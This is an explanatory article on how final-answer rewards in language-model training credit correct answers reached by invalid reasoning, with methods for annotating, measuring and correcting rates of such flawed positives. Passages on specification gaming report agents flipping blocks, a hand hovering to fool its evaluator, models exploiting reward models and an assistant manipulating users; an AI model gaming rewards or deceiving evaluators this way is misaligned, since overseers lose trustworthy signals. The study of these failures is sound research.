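# Rewards that pay for correct answers reached by incorrect reasoning, and how to detect them

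## What it means for a reward to pay for wrong reasoning

Developers teach language models to solve mathematics problems, write programs and answer science questions partly by reinforcement learning. The model tries a problem many times, a program scores each try, and training makes the high-scoring tries more likely. Very often the score depends only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through an invalid step, a guess or a remembered result gets the same score as one with correct reasoning.

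*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes an example from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The task is to find how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days, given that he changes his mask two times every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model correctly multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day. It then writes that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2, and answers 12, which matches the answer key.

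Every final answer in GSM8K is a whole number, so a program can grade a solution by comparing its final answer with the reference answer as strings. Both are "12" here, so the solution gets full marks. A teacher would stop at the second line. The multiplication is the right one, and a charitable reader can guess what the model should have written, but a pupil who did not already know the method could not learn it from this solution. Uesato and colleagues asked their human annotators to mark the first "major mistake" in a solution, which includes any step "where the information expressed is incorrect", and they counted everything from that step onward as incorrect. By that rule, only the first line of the face-mask solution passes, and even the final "12" counts as incorrect because it comes after the mistake. They "lemon-picked" this solution, meaning they chose it because it was bad, so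 it is evidence that such errors happen but not of how often.

### From next words to rewards

Given some text, a language model computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To write a solution, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The solution to a word problem is a series of lines, or steps, and the last one states the answer. Because tokens are picked partly at random, the model writes different solutions to the same problem on different tries. Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 solutions per problem.

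In reinforcement learning, the model is called a *policy*, a rule that gives probabilities for what to do next in a given situation. Uesato and colleagues treat each step as one action, based on the problem and the steps so far, while *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) treats the whole response as the policy's output. A *reward* is a number that scores the result, and *reinforcement learning* adjusts the policy's parameters so that its later output earns more reward on average. The *checker* is whatever decides the score, such as a program that matches answers, a test suite for code, another trained model, or a proof checker.

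For many tasks, nobody can write down a rule for a good answer, so developers use a learned reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. Finally, they sample answers from the first model and use the second model's scores as the reward. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes how a verification function can replace the reward model when a problem has a known answer. In the simplest case, the function returns 1 if the answer equals the one in the key and 0 otherwise.

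That function is a *final-answer reward*. Papers also call it an outcome reward or a verifiable reward, and they call training with it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A *process reward* depends instead on whether the steps are valid. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) likewise distinguishes feedback on the final result from feedback on each step.

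Grading final answers takes much less work than grading reasoning steps. An answer key for GSM8K needs one to four tokens per problem, while a written-out solution needs hundreds. Marking each step takes even more work. Uesato and colleagues had no program that could reliably tell whether an intermediate step was correct, so people supplied 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to grade-school arithmetic problems.

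DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the final-answer reward popular. For mathematics the model had to put its answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and a rule compared it with the key. A second reward of equal weight covered layout only. The company left the reasoning itself unconstrained on purpose, on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. Its training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), sampled 16 solutions to each question and gave each one an "advantage":

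advantage = (reward of this solution − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes a solution more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose that 4 of the 16 solutions reach the right answer and all 16 follow the layout. The mean answer reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each of the four correct solutions has an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the other twelve about −0.6. If one of the four contains "2 days in a day", its advantage is still about +1.7, the same as for the three with sound reasoning, because the formula uses only each solution's reward.

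The model behind the face-mask example learned by a cruder method with the same property. Uesato and colleagues generated solutions, kept those with the right final answer, and trained the model to imitate what they had kept. (They did find more reasoning errors after this than after training on human-written solutions.)

### The intended reward and the given reward

The worry is older than language models that write out their reasoning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described objectives with an easy solution that meets their literal terms but defeats their purpose, such as a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and disables its own vision. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) compared the problem to a student who copies another's homework to get the right answers. Ought's *The spectrum* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) framed the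 problem as a choice between supervising outcomes and supervising process, and argued for process partly because systems can game any measure of outcomes.

A more recent survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes the reward that captures what developers want from the proxy reward used in training, and defines the gap as the first minus the second. It calls a reward misspecified whenever the proxy does not preserve the order in which the intended reward ranks outputs.

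Suppose a designer intends to give a reward of 1 for a *sound solution*, meaning a correct final answer with valid reasoning, and 0 for anything else. The face-mask solution has an intended reward of 0 but receives 1, so the gap (intended minus given) is −1. A sound solution to the same problem should receive 1 and does. The checker therefore scores the two solutions equally although the designer ranks the sound one higher, which is enough to make the reward misspecified. The gap can also be positive. If a sound solution ends in "0.5" and the answer key has "1/2", a checker that compares strings gives 0 where the designer intended 1.

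All of this depends on what the designer intends to reward, and Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, that this is a choice. Most work intends to reward only a correct final answer, and by that standard the face-mask solution earned its reward. Uesato and colleagues accept this choice where users can quickly check an answer themselves. It is harder to defend in a tutoring program, or in question answering where a reader cannot rely on an answer without seeing its sources. Anyone who audits a reward therefore has to write down the intended reward first, so that they can compare the actual reward with it.

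A reward can differ from what its designers intended because a rule tests too little or because a trained reward model has learned the wrong thing, and the two problems need different repairs. Krakovna and colleagues give an example of each. In a Lego-stacking task, the designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the red block over. The rule needed further conditions, for instance that the red block's top face be above its bottom face. In a grasping task, the reward came from human feedback, and a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it looked to the evaluator as if it were grasping. The stated criterion was fine, but the evaluator misjudged whether the hand met it, and a reward model that learns from such judgements learns the error too.

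A final-answer reward that accepts "2 days in a day" has the same kind of flaw as the Lego block reward. Neither more training data nor a better answer matcher will fix it, because the checker has no trained part to correct and never tests the steps. A test of the steps has to be added. For reasoning in ordinary prose, that test will usually be a trained model, which can be exploited as in the grasping hand example. DeepSeek-AI gave this as a reason for avoiding learned reward models on reasoning tasks, whether they scored answers or steps, after observing that models exploit them during large-scale training. Its choice of a final-answer reward was therefore deliberate, accepting unchecked reasoning to avoid an exploitable reward model and the resources needed to retrain it.

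### Counting a checker's errors

A *flawed positive* is a solution whose final answer is correct but whose written reasoning contains an invalid step or lacks an essential one. The term comes from ByteDance Seed's *FAPO* (2025), which applies it to solutions sampled during training and lists answer-guessing and skipped reasoning as typical patterns. Uesato and colleagues caution that the text of a solution need not represent the computation inside the network, so the term describes a fault in the text, not necessarily in that computation.

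A checker makes a *wrong acceptance* when it passes something that should fail under the intended reward, and a *wrong rejection* when it fails something that should pass. For example, an answer matcher that passes the face-mask solution has matched the answer correctly, but it has made a wrong acceptance if it is being used to test for sound reasoning.

An invented example shows how researchers score a detector of reasoning errors, such as a language model instructed to look for them. People read 100 solutions that all have the right final answer and find flaws in 20. The detector reads the same 100 and flags 16.

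| | People find a flaw | People find no flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the solution | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Detector passes the solution | 8 | 76 | 84 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged solutions that are flawed (12 of 16, or 0.75). *Recall* is the share of flawed solutions that the detector flags (12 of 20, or 0.60). *F1* combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here is 0.67. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) score detectors this way in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, with human verdicts as the standard. The eight flawed solutions that the detector missed, at the lower left, are wrong acceptances, and the four sound solutions that it flagged, at the upper right, are wrong rejections.

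Plain agreement would be a poor substitute for F1. The detector agrees with people on 88 of the 100 solutions, but a detector that never flags anything would agree on 80. F1 is also harder to inflate than precision or recall alone. For example, a detector that flags all 100 solutions has perfect recall but an F1 of only 0.33.

These figures depend on which class counts as the target. If the target is sound solutions instead of flawed ones, the same detector and table give a precision of 76 out of 84, a recall of 76 out of 80 and an F1 of 0.93. Readers therefore need to know the target class to interpret an F1 in a paper. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based answer checkers reach a precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics, with average recall between 0.86 and 0.93 (on general science questions, recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58). The target there is a correct final answer, so the high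 precision means that nearly every solution these checkers accept has the right answer. It doesn't measure whether the steps are sound.

"False positive" is a confusing term in this literature because it has two meanings. Wang, Yang and colleagues use it for a solution with a correct answer and flawed reasoning, as do Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. Gupta and Joshi use it for a checker's error in which an incorrect response is rewarded. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) also mean a checker's error when they write in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models have high false-positive rates, because the models declare incorrect proofs valid. As Gupta and Joshi note, the two meanings coincide only if the intended reward requires valid reasoning.

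Even then, the two rates differ because they have different denominators. Wang, Yang and colleagues divide the number of flawed solutions by the number of solutions with a correct answer, which for the table above gives 20 out of 100, or 20%. Gupta and Joshi divide the number of undeserving responses that the checker rewards by the number of all undeserving responses. If only sound reasoning deserves a reward, the detector's rate on these solutions is 8 out of 20, or 40%, and a plain answer matcher's is 20 out of 20, or 100%.

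### What an answer filter leaves behind

Wrong final answers are easy to catch. A company that wants worked examples for pupils can generate thousands of solutions, compare the final answers with the key and discard every mismatch. The face-mask solution passes this test, as does any other solution that reaches the correct answer by incorrect reasoning. Generating and filtering more solutions yields more of these flawed solutions as well as more sound ones. Uesato and colleagues therefore count reasoning errors only among solutions with correct answers, because, they write, the errors of interest from a safety point of view are those that remain after the easy test.

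The success of final-answer rewards makes the remaining errors in reasoning easy to overlook. Shao and colleagues credit these rewards with improving models from poor to near-perfect results in a single year on AIME and HMMT, two competitions that mark mainly the final answer. They add that models trained this way still frequently write invalid proofs. A proof often has no final number to match, so the reward does not apply to it, and its correctness depends entirely on the reasoning, which the reward does not check.

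Mathematics may be a favourable case for rewarding only final answers. A wrong step in a calculation usually leads to a wrong result, so filtering out wrong answers also removes much of the bad reasoning. Uesato and colleagues therefore expected final-answer and process rewards to agree more closely in mathematics than in other domains. Elsewhere, undesirable behaviour can itself raise the reward. Their example is an assistant rewarded for reported user satisfaction, which it can increase by manipulating users.

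## Deciding what counts as incorrect reasoning

After a program discards the wrong answers, people have to read the remaining solutions and decide which are flawed. Two solutions printed by Mang and colleagues show why these readers need a rule before they start. In the problem, a point is reflected in the x-axis, moved up 2 units, and then reflected in the y-axis. After six rounds of these steps the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it began.

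One model tried to undo the six rounds of three moves each but treated each move as a whole round, so it undid only two rounds. It still got the right answer, (−7, −1), because two rounds always bring a point back to where it was. Another model proved that fact and concluded that six rounds change nothing, but wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) while checking its answer. Mang and colleagues count both solutions as flawed. Many teachers would fail only the first, and by that standard the same set of solutions would have a lower rate of flaws.

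### Three published standards

Uesato and colleagues had annotators look for a "major mistake", which covers both incorrect information and any step that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. In *ProcessBench*, a set of 3,400 solutions, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also had experts locate only the first error, because it can be debatable whether the steps after it are correct. For example, if a solution computes x = 2 where x should be 3, the later lines may apply valid algebra to a wrong number.

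Wang, Yang and colleagues list four kinds of error. A *jump in reasoning* omits an essential step or calculation. A *logical error* misapplies a theorem, contradicts an earlier line or relies on an unjustified assumption. A *calculation error* is a mistake in arithmetic or algebra, and a *conceptual error* misreads a concept or the problem. Annotators may ignore minor errors that do not affect the final answer.

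Mang and colleagues derived their categories from 680 solutions by a small model trained on final answers. The model wrote four solutions to each of 170 problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read the solutions and proposed a list of flaws. Four annotators with university training in mathematics then applied the list and described any flaws it did not cover. Most of the six resulting categories describe both the error and the luck that made the answer correct anyway. The examples below follow the paper's, with invented details where the paper gives only an outline.

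| Category | Count | Example with a correct answer | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | 34 | Find the largest x with x² = 2x. Divide both sides by x to get x = 2. | The division is invalid if x = 0, and it loses that solution. |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Simplify 16/64. Cancel the sixes to get 1/4. | The same method turns 12/24 into 1/4. |
| Inductive overgeneralization | 21 | Is n² + n always even? It is 2, 6 and 12 for n = 1, 2 and 3, so yes. | Three cases do not settle the rest. A proof would note that n² + n = n(n + 1), and that one of two neighbouring integers is even. |
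| Miracle steps | 21 | A wrong equation gives x = −827. The next line says x = 73, which is correct. | Nothing leads to 73. |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Find the greatest area of a triangle with perimeter 12. Assume that it is equilateral and get 4√3. | The equilateral triangle does have the greatest area, but the solution gives no reason. |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Find the absolute value of x if x − 2 = 3. Write x = −5 and answer 5. | x is 5, and taking the absolute value hides the wrong sign. |

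The format of competition answers can make it more likely that a wrong solution produces the correct final answer. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers, so a problem whose natural answer is a fraction m/n may ask for m + n. Mang and colleagues describe a solution that uses invalid reasoning to find a probability of 9/20 when the true value is 7/22, but still gives the correct final answer because m + n is 29 for both fractions.

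### How far to trust the categories

The counts add up to only 131 and come from one model, so they are a poor guide to another model's faults. A solution can also belong in several categories. In one example from Mang and colleagues, the model has to find every pair of functions f and g that satisfies a certain equation. It tries two pairs that fail, states the correct pair without deriving it (a miracle step), checks it only for n = 1 (an overgeneralization), and then miscalculates f(f(n)) as n² when it should be n (an irrelevant error).

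*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) measured how much such overlaps can matter, though in wrong answers rather than flawed positives. A language model checked 1,546 wrong solutions to word problems for several kinds of failure, and 50.1% showed more than one. A program then gave each solution the first label that fitted. The share given the main label, for solutions that identify a necessary detail and then drop or misuse it, ranged from 26.4% to 76.4% depending only on the order in which the program tried the labels.

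Zheng and colleagues did not ask their experts to label error types, because they considered it intractable. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had physicists look for the first false step in solutions to hard physics questions. The researchers piloted an error-type field but dropped it after two of the types accounted for about three quarters of the judgements. Categories are useful for teaching annotators what to look for, but an audit's main figure should be based on a verdict of sound or flawed.

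### Where the standards disagree

Yeadon and colleagues also published detailed rules for difficult cases. Four such cases divide their standard and the three described above, if annotators take each one literally:

| Case | Uesato and colleagues | Wang, Yang and colleagues | Mang and colleagues | Yeadon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An error that the solution later corrects | Flawed | Annotator decides | Sound | Flawed |
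| A true claim without its derivation | Sound | Flawed if the missing step is essential | Flawed if a key result comes from nowhere | Sound |
| A true rule inferred from a few cases | Sound | Flawed | Flawed | Sound |
| A slip that leaves the answer unchanged | Flawed | Annotator decides | Flawed | Flawed |

Most of the differences arise because Uesato, Yeadon and their colleagues mainly check whether each statement is true, while Wang, Mang and their colleagues also check whether the solution justifies it. Catching lucky guesses requires the second check, because a correct guess contains no false statement.

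**Corrected errors.** Mang and colleagues tell their model judge to ignore passages such as "1+1=3 wait, 1+1=2". Under the rules of Yeadon and colleagues, a false statement counts as an error even if the solution later corrects it. A solution may propose an approach and abandon it, but wrong algebra used to reject the approach is an error. When their pilot annotators discussed the results, they disagreed most about this treatment of exploration. For models that write out their thinking, the more lenient rule seems better, since an open correction doesn't mislead the reader. But the correction has to be open. The jump from −827 to 73 also replaces a wrong number with a right one, but it is a miracle step because the solution never explains the change.

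**Skipped steps.** Some omissions clearly count as incorrect reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues show a solution with seven headed steps, including "Derive a formula for the sum of intersection sizes". The solution contains no formula or calculation but ends with the correct answer, 245. At the other extreme, an annotator for Uesato and colleagues failed a solution because of a blank line before the final answer, although the researchers considered the solution correct.

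Between these extremes, whether a grader judges the reasoning incorrect depends on what the grader already knows. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate assistants gave the same grade for solution quality 87% of the time, but a language model matched the graduates only 67% of the time. This was partly because the model marked students down for skipping steps that the course's conventions allowed them to omit. Human experts make a similar mistake. *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level proofs, found that a solution's second grader sometimes rejected it because they did not know that a theorem it cited existed and applied.

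**Patterns.** One competition problem that Mang and colleagues used concerns a triangle of numbers with a 1 at each end of every row. Each remaining entry is 1 more than the sum of the two entries above it. The task is to find the last digit of the sum of row 2023. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 found by enumeration that a quantity U had the same value at 21 as at 1, and claimed without proof that it was periodic. If U is the last digit of the row sum, it does repeat every 20 rows, but a matching value doesn't prove this. Rows 1 and 7 both give 1, while the rows after them give 2 and 8. A proof needs the fact that each row sum is twice the previous sum, plus the previous row's number, minus 1. The next last digit therefore depends only on the current last digit and the last digit of the row number, and both are the same at rows 1 and 21. An annotator who passes the solution because the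 claim is true would be passing a method that gives wrong answers if applied to rows 1 and 7.

Wang, Yang and colleagues let annotators ignore harmless slips, but their own example of a calculation error is one. The model needed the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 and computed the sum as 3.31758. The sum is about 3.847, so the whole-number part is 3 either way. Their example of a conceptual error is also harmless. The model replaced a power tower of twenty-four 24s with a tower of four, and both numbers end in 6. Because the rule only says that annotators "may" disregard such errors, two people can both follow it and reach opposite verdicts.

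### How much annotators disagree

Uesato and colleagues had two people read each of 200 solutions with correct answers for each model. For one model trained on final answers, 7.9% of the solutions were flawed if both raters had to find a mistake, and 31.7% if one rater was enough. The paper reports the average, 19.8%. Only one rater found a mistake in about three quarters of the flagged solutions. For the model with the fewest reasoning errors, the two figures were 0.0% and 6.8%, so the raters never flagged the same solution.

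The raters gave the same verdict 87% of the time, but plain agreement is again flattering when most solutions look fine. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Here it was 0.34, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 80%. On training solutions, which came from problems that the model usually got wrong, the raters' agreement on the location of the first mistake had a kappa of 0.915. The researchers had already used the same data to remove the least consistent raters, which slightly inflates the figure. They attribute the difference to the kind of mistake, which is often clear-cut when the answer is wrong but can be subtle when the answer is right.

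The pilot by Yeadon and colleagues had the same pattern. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 93% of cases, on whether the reasoning contained an error in 86%, and on the exact step containing the error in 43%. On *IMProofBench*, graders agreed on the end result 93.7% of the time and on whether the logic was incorrect 66.7%.

Better instructions can remove some of this disagreement. In Beesetty's study, a language model and a human rater at first agreed poorly about the main category, with a kappa of 0.147. When the model was given the same definition, example and question as the human, kappa rose to 0.636, close to the 0.659 between two humans. Other disagreements occur because someone misses an error. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, refined their instructions in a pilot of about 300 proofs and recruited judges with experience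 of olympiad mathematics. Pairs of judges agreed on 90.4% of proofs, and most disagreements came from errors that one judge had overlooked. The researchers estimate that each judge errs 5% of the time, assuming that judges err independently. This estimate may be too low, since both judges can miss the same subtle error.

Auditors also have to decide what to do with disputed solutions. Zheng and colleagues added experts, up to five in total, until three agreed, and discarded the solution if three never agreed. This removed about 30% of the solutions, presumably including many borderline ones, so a rate calculated from the rest may not hold for the whole set. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts graded 48 solutions independently and then settled their disagreements together. That suits an audit better because every solution stays in the count.

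### A written standard for annotators

If the intended reward requires sound reasoning, an audit of mathematical solutions could use these instructions:

1. Read only solutions with a correct final answer. Check each step yourself before you look at the reference solution, and accept any valid method.
2. Mark the first step that states something false, does not follow from earlier steps, or lacks an essential justification. Explain the problem in one sentence.
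3. Treat a missing justification as essential if a reader at the agreed level (for example, a good final-year school pupil) could not supply it in two lines. Look up an unfamiliar theorem before you reject it.
4. Ignore abandoned attempts, and ignore errors that the solution openly corrects before relying on them. Do not ignore an unexplained change from a wrong result to a right one.
5. Require an argument that covers every case for any claim about every case. Checking all of a finite number of cases is enough.
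6. If you find a slip, correct it and leave the method alone. If the remaining steps still lead to the answer, record a harmless slip and keep reading.
7. Choose one verdict: sound, harmless slip, flawed, or unable to judge.

Under rule 6, the model that wrote (7, 1) while checking its answer made a harmless slip. The reasoning of the model that confused moves with rounds is flawed, because correcting its error means replacing its method. Yeadon and colleagues deliberately avoided asking how much an error matters, because they considered that judgement less reliable. Recording harmless slips separately lets readers who prefer the stricter standard count them as flaws.

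Annotators should practise on the disputed cases and take a test before they start. Uesato and colleagues required candidates to find the first mistake in at least three of four solutions, and accepted only 21 of 91. Two people should then read every solution independently and discuss their disagreements. The organisers should publish the share of solutions that both flagged, the share that at least one flagged, and the share they agreed on after discussion.

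## Measuring how often correct answers rest on incorrect reasoning

Annotators' verdicts give the *flawed-positive rate*, the share of solutions with a correct final answer that have flawed reasoning. The denominator is easy to get wrong. For *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had graduate students in mathematics read solutions to 146 competition problems by two models trained on final answers, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The models got 117 answers right, and 58 of those solutions were sound. The paper's main figure for sound reasoning, 39.7%, is 58 out of all 146 problems, including those with wrong answers. The flawed-positive rate is 59 out of 117, or 50.4%. The researchers also mixed up the flawed and sound shares for one group of problems, giving 57.7% as the flawed share in their introduction but as the sound share in their results.

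To estimate how often a model's correct answers rest on incorrect reasoning, an auditor samples solutions with correct answers at each level of difficulty. People label some of them, and a judge, which is a language model instructed to look for flaws, labels many more. The auditor then corrects the judge's count for its errors and reports an interval around the result.

### Choosing which solutions to read

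The rate usually rises with difficulty, so the sample has to cover easy and hard problems. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) made an early count for Minerva, a Google model for mathematics and science. They read its answers to 20 problems from each of the five difficulty levels in MATH, a collection of school competition problems. The flawed-positive rate was under 5% at levels 1 and 3, 10% at level 2, 15% at level 4 and 30% at level 5. Weighting each level by how often the model answered correctly gave an average of 8%, while an unweighted mean would be at least 11%.

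Suppose a model answers 700 easy problems and 300 hard ones correctly. People read 100 of the solutions from each group and find flawed reasoning in 5 of the easy ones and 40 of the hard ones. Weighting each group by its share of the correct answers gives an estimated flaw rate of 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40% = 15.5%. Pooling the 200 solutions would give 22.5%, which is too high because hard problems make up half of the sample but only 30% of the correct answers.

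Part of the rise with difficulty is simple arithmetic. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, write α for the probability that a model reasons validly and ε for the probability that invalid reasoning leads to the right answer anyway. If valid reasoning always gives the right answer, then the share of right answers is α + ε(1 − α), and it follows that

flawed-positive rate = ε(1 − α) ÷ [α + ε(1 − α)]

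Suppose invalid reasoning reaches the correct answer 5% of the time (ε = 5%). If the model reasons validly on 80% of attempts, the flawed-positive rate is 1.2%. On harder problems, where it reasons validly on only 10% of attempts, the rate rises to 31% even though ε is the same. We can therefore learn little about a model from its flawed-positive rate without a description of the problems.

Several solutions to the same problem often share a flaw, so they provide less information than the same number of solutions to different problems. The simplest remedy is to read one solution per problem, as *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) did in its human check.

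Measuring rare flaws takes a larger sample. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a planned audit of 2,400 solutions. The researchers had first planned 1,200, but at a rate of 10% that would yield only about 120 flawed positives. If a pilot suggests that even 2,400 will yield fewer than 200, they will add correct-answer solutions whose steps score low on an automatic check.

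Adding suspicious solutions to the sample would inflate the rate, so the researchers weight each solution by the inverse of its chance of selection. For example, if annotators read half of the suspicious solutions and a tenth of the rest, each suspicious one counts as 2 and each of the others as 10. The researchers fix these rules before they see any labels. They hide the final answer while annotators check the reasoning, which makes it harder for a correct answer to influence their view of the steps. They then reveal the answer and ask whether it follows from the reasoning.

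### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose people read 400 randomly chosen solutions with correct answers and find that 100 are flawed. A judge reads the same 400 and flags 85 of the 100 flawed solutions and 30 of the 300 sound ones, so its catch rate is 85% and its false-flag rate is 10%. It then reads 2,000 more solutions from the same pool and flags 600, or 30%.

Some of those flags are correct and others are false:

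flagged share = catch rate × true rate + false-flag rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate) = (0.30 − 0.10) ÷ (0.85 − 0.10) = 26.7%

The correction fails if the judge flags sound solutions almost as often as flawed ones, because the denominator is then close to zero. A negative result means the judge's error rates on the hand-labelled solutions do not hold for the rest.

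Counts published by Mang and colleagues allow a test of the correction on real data. People and Gemini 2.5 Pro both read 859 solutions with correct answers, written by two small models for four sets of problems. On MATH, people found flaws in 44 of 316 solutions (13.9%), but Gemini flagged 94 (29.7%). On the other three sets, Gemini caught 251 of 260 flawed solutions and falsely flagged 43 of 283 sound ones. Correcting Gemini's MATH figure with those error rates lowers it to 17.9%, which removes three quarters of the excess over the human figure. The rest remains mainly because Gemini falsely flagged 18.4% of the sound solutions on MATH and only 15.2% elsewhere. An auditor should therefore measure the judge's errors on the kind of problem the audit covers.

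Mang and colleagues write that Gemini makes "very few spurious accusations" and report a precision of 98.1%, but that figure is the share of solutions Gemini accepted as sound that people also considered sound. Precision for the solutions it flagged as flawed is only 76%, because people considered 93 of those 388 solutions sound.

A figure that isn't corrected for the judge's errors can be far off. Ye and colleagues analysed 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Claude classified 26.28% of the responses with correct answers as having flawed reasoning. They report no error rates for Claude on this task. If it made errors as often as Gemini did in Mang and colleagues' study, the true rate would be about 12%.

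A judge can also undercount. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) automatically audited GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for "hacks", or shortcuts to the right answer. Experts with PhDs checked a sample, and correcting for the auditor's errors raised the estimated rate of hacks from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry.

That correction uses the share of the judge's flags that experts confirm and the share of its passes that they find flawed. In the invented audit, 85 of 115 flags were right (73.9%) and 15 of 285 passes were wrong (5.3%). The estimate for the 2,000 further solutions is then

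0.30 × 73.9% + 0.70 × 5.3% = 25.9%

This version needs a random hand-labelled sample from the same pool, because a flag is more likely to be right where flaws are common. Catch and false-flag rates do not depend directly on how common flaws are, so they are better for applying a judge's measured performance to another model's answers. But they can still change with the problems, as the MATH example shows.

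### Putting an interval around the rate

Mang and colleagues tested leading models on 32 hard questions and had people read every solution. GPT-5 got 29 right answers, 4 of them with flawed reasoning, which is a rate of 13.8%. A sample this small leaves a lot of uncertainty. One standard 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

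where p is the observed rate, n is the number of right-answer solutions and z is 1.96. For 4 out of 29, the centre is 18.0% and the half-width is 12.5 points, so the interval runs from about 5% to 31%. For o4-mini, with 12 flawed solutions out of 25, it runs from 30% to 67%.

The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small samples and extreme rates. In the study by Guo and colleagues, all 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems had flawed reasoning. For this result, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which shows no uncertainty despite the small sample, while the Wilson interval runs from 77% to 100%.

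A corrected rate has a wider interval than the judge's raw count, because the judge's error rates are estimates too. If r is the corrected rate, its variance is approximately

[Var(flagged share) + r² × Var(catch rate) + (1 − r)² × Var(false-flag rate)] ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)²

Each variance on the right is p(1 − p)/n for that share. In the invented audit, the result is 26.7% ± 4.9 points. Even if the judge read an unlimited number of solutions, the margin would fall only to 4.1 points, because the uncertainty about its error rates would remain.

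The 400 hand-labelled solutions alone give 25% ± 4.2 points, so using the judge this way added nothing. The version based on confirmed flags and wrong passes is more precise, at 25.9% ± 3.3 points, because it also makes use of the hand-labelled sample being random. Before paying for thousands of judge verdicts, an auditor should check whether they will narrow the interval more than another hundred human labels would.

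### Rates that researchers have found

Dekoninck and colleagues used MathArena, a collection of recent competition problems with final answers. They kept only solutions with the right answer, generating new ones if necessary, and had former olympiad contestants grade the reasoning. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar final-answer accuracy, but when a valid proof was also required, Gemini's accuracy fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. They report that only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. The share of o3's right answers that lacked a correct proof is about a third if that figure covers all problems, or 40.5% if it covers only right answers.

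*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tests proofs using problems whose final answers can be checked automatically. It turns olympiad-level inequalities into questions that ask for either the best possible constant or the relation between two expressions. Four model judges checked the solutions for generalization from examples, logical gaps, unjustified approximations and arithmetic errors. Grok 3 mini got 71.5% of the 200 final answers right, but only 6.0% of its solutions both reached the right answer and passed all four judges. For o3, the figures were 37.0% and 21.0%.

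The flawed-positive rates in the table below are calculated from such pairs of figures where a paper does not give them directly.

| Study | Model | Problems | Who judged the reasoning | Flawed share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewkowycz and colleagues | Minerva 62B | MATH | Researchers | 8% |
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics problems | Claude, uncorrected | 26% |
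| Guo and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B | Olympiad and similar problems | Graduate students | 50% |
| Mang and colleagues | GPT-5 | 32 hard questions | Human annotators | 14% |
| Mang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | The same 32 questions | Human annotators | 30% |
| Mang and colleagues | o4-mini | The same 32 questions | Human annotators | 48% |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MathArena | Former olympiad contestants | About 10% |
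| Dekoninck and colleagues | o3 | MathArena | Former olympiad contestants | 33–41% |
| Sheng and colleagues | o3 | Inequalities | Four model judges | 43% |
| Sheng and colleagues | Grok 3 mini | Inequalities | Four model judges | 92% |
| *Right Answer, Wrong Method* | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | IMO-style problems and Humanity's Last Exam | PhD experts | 46% |

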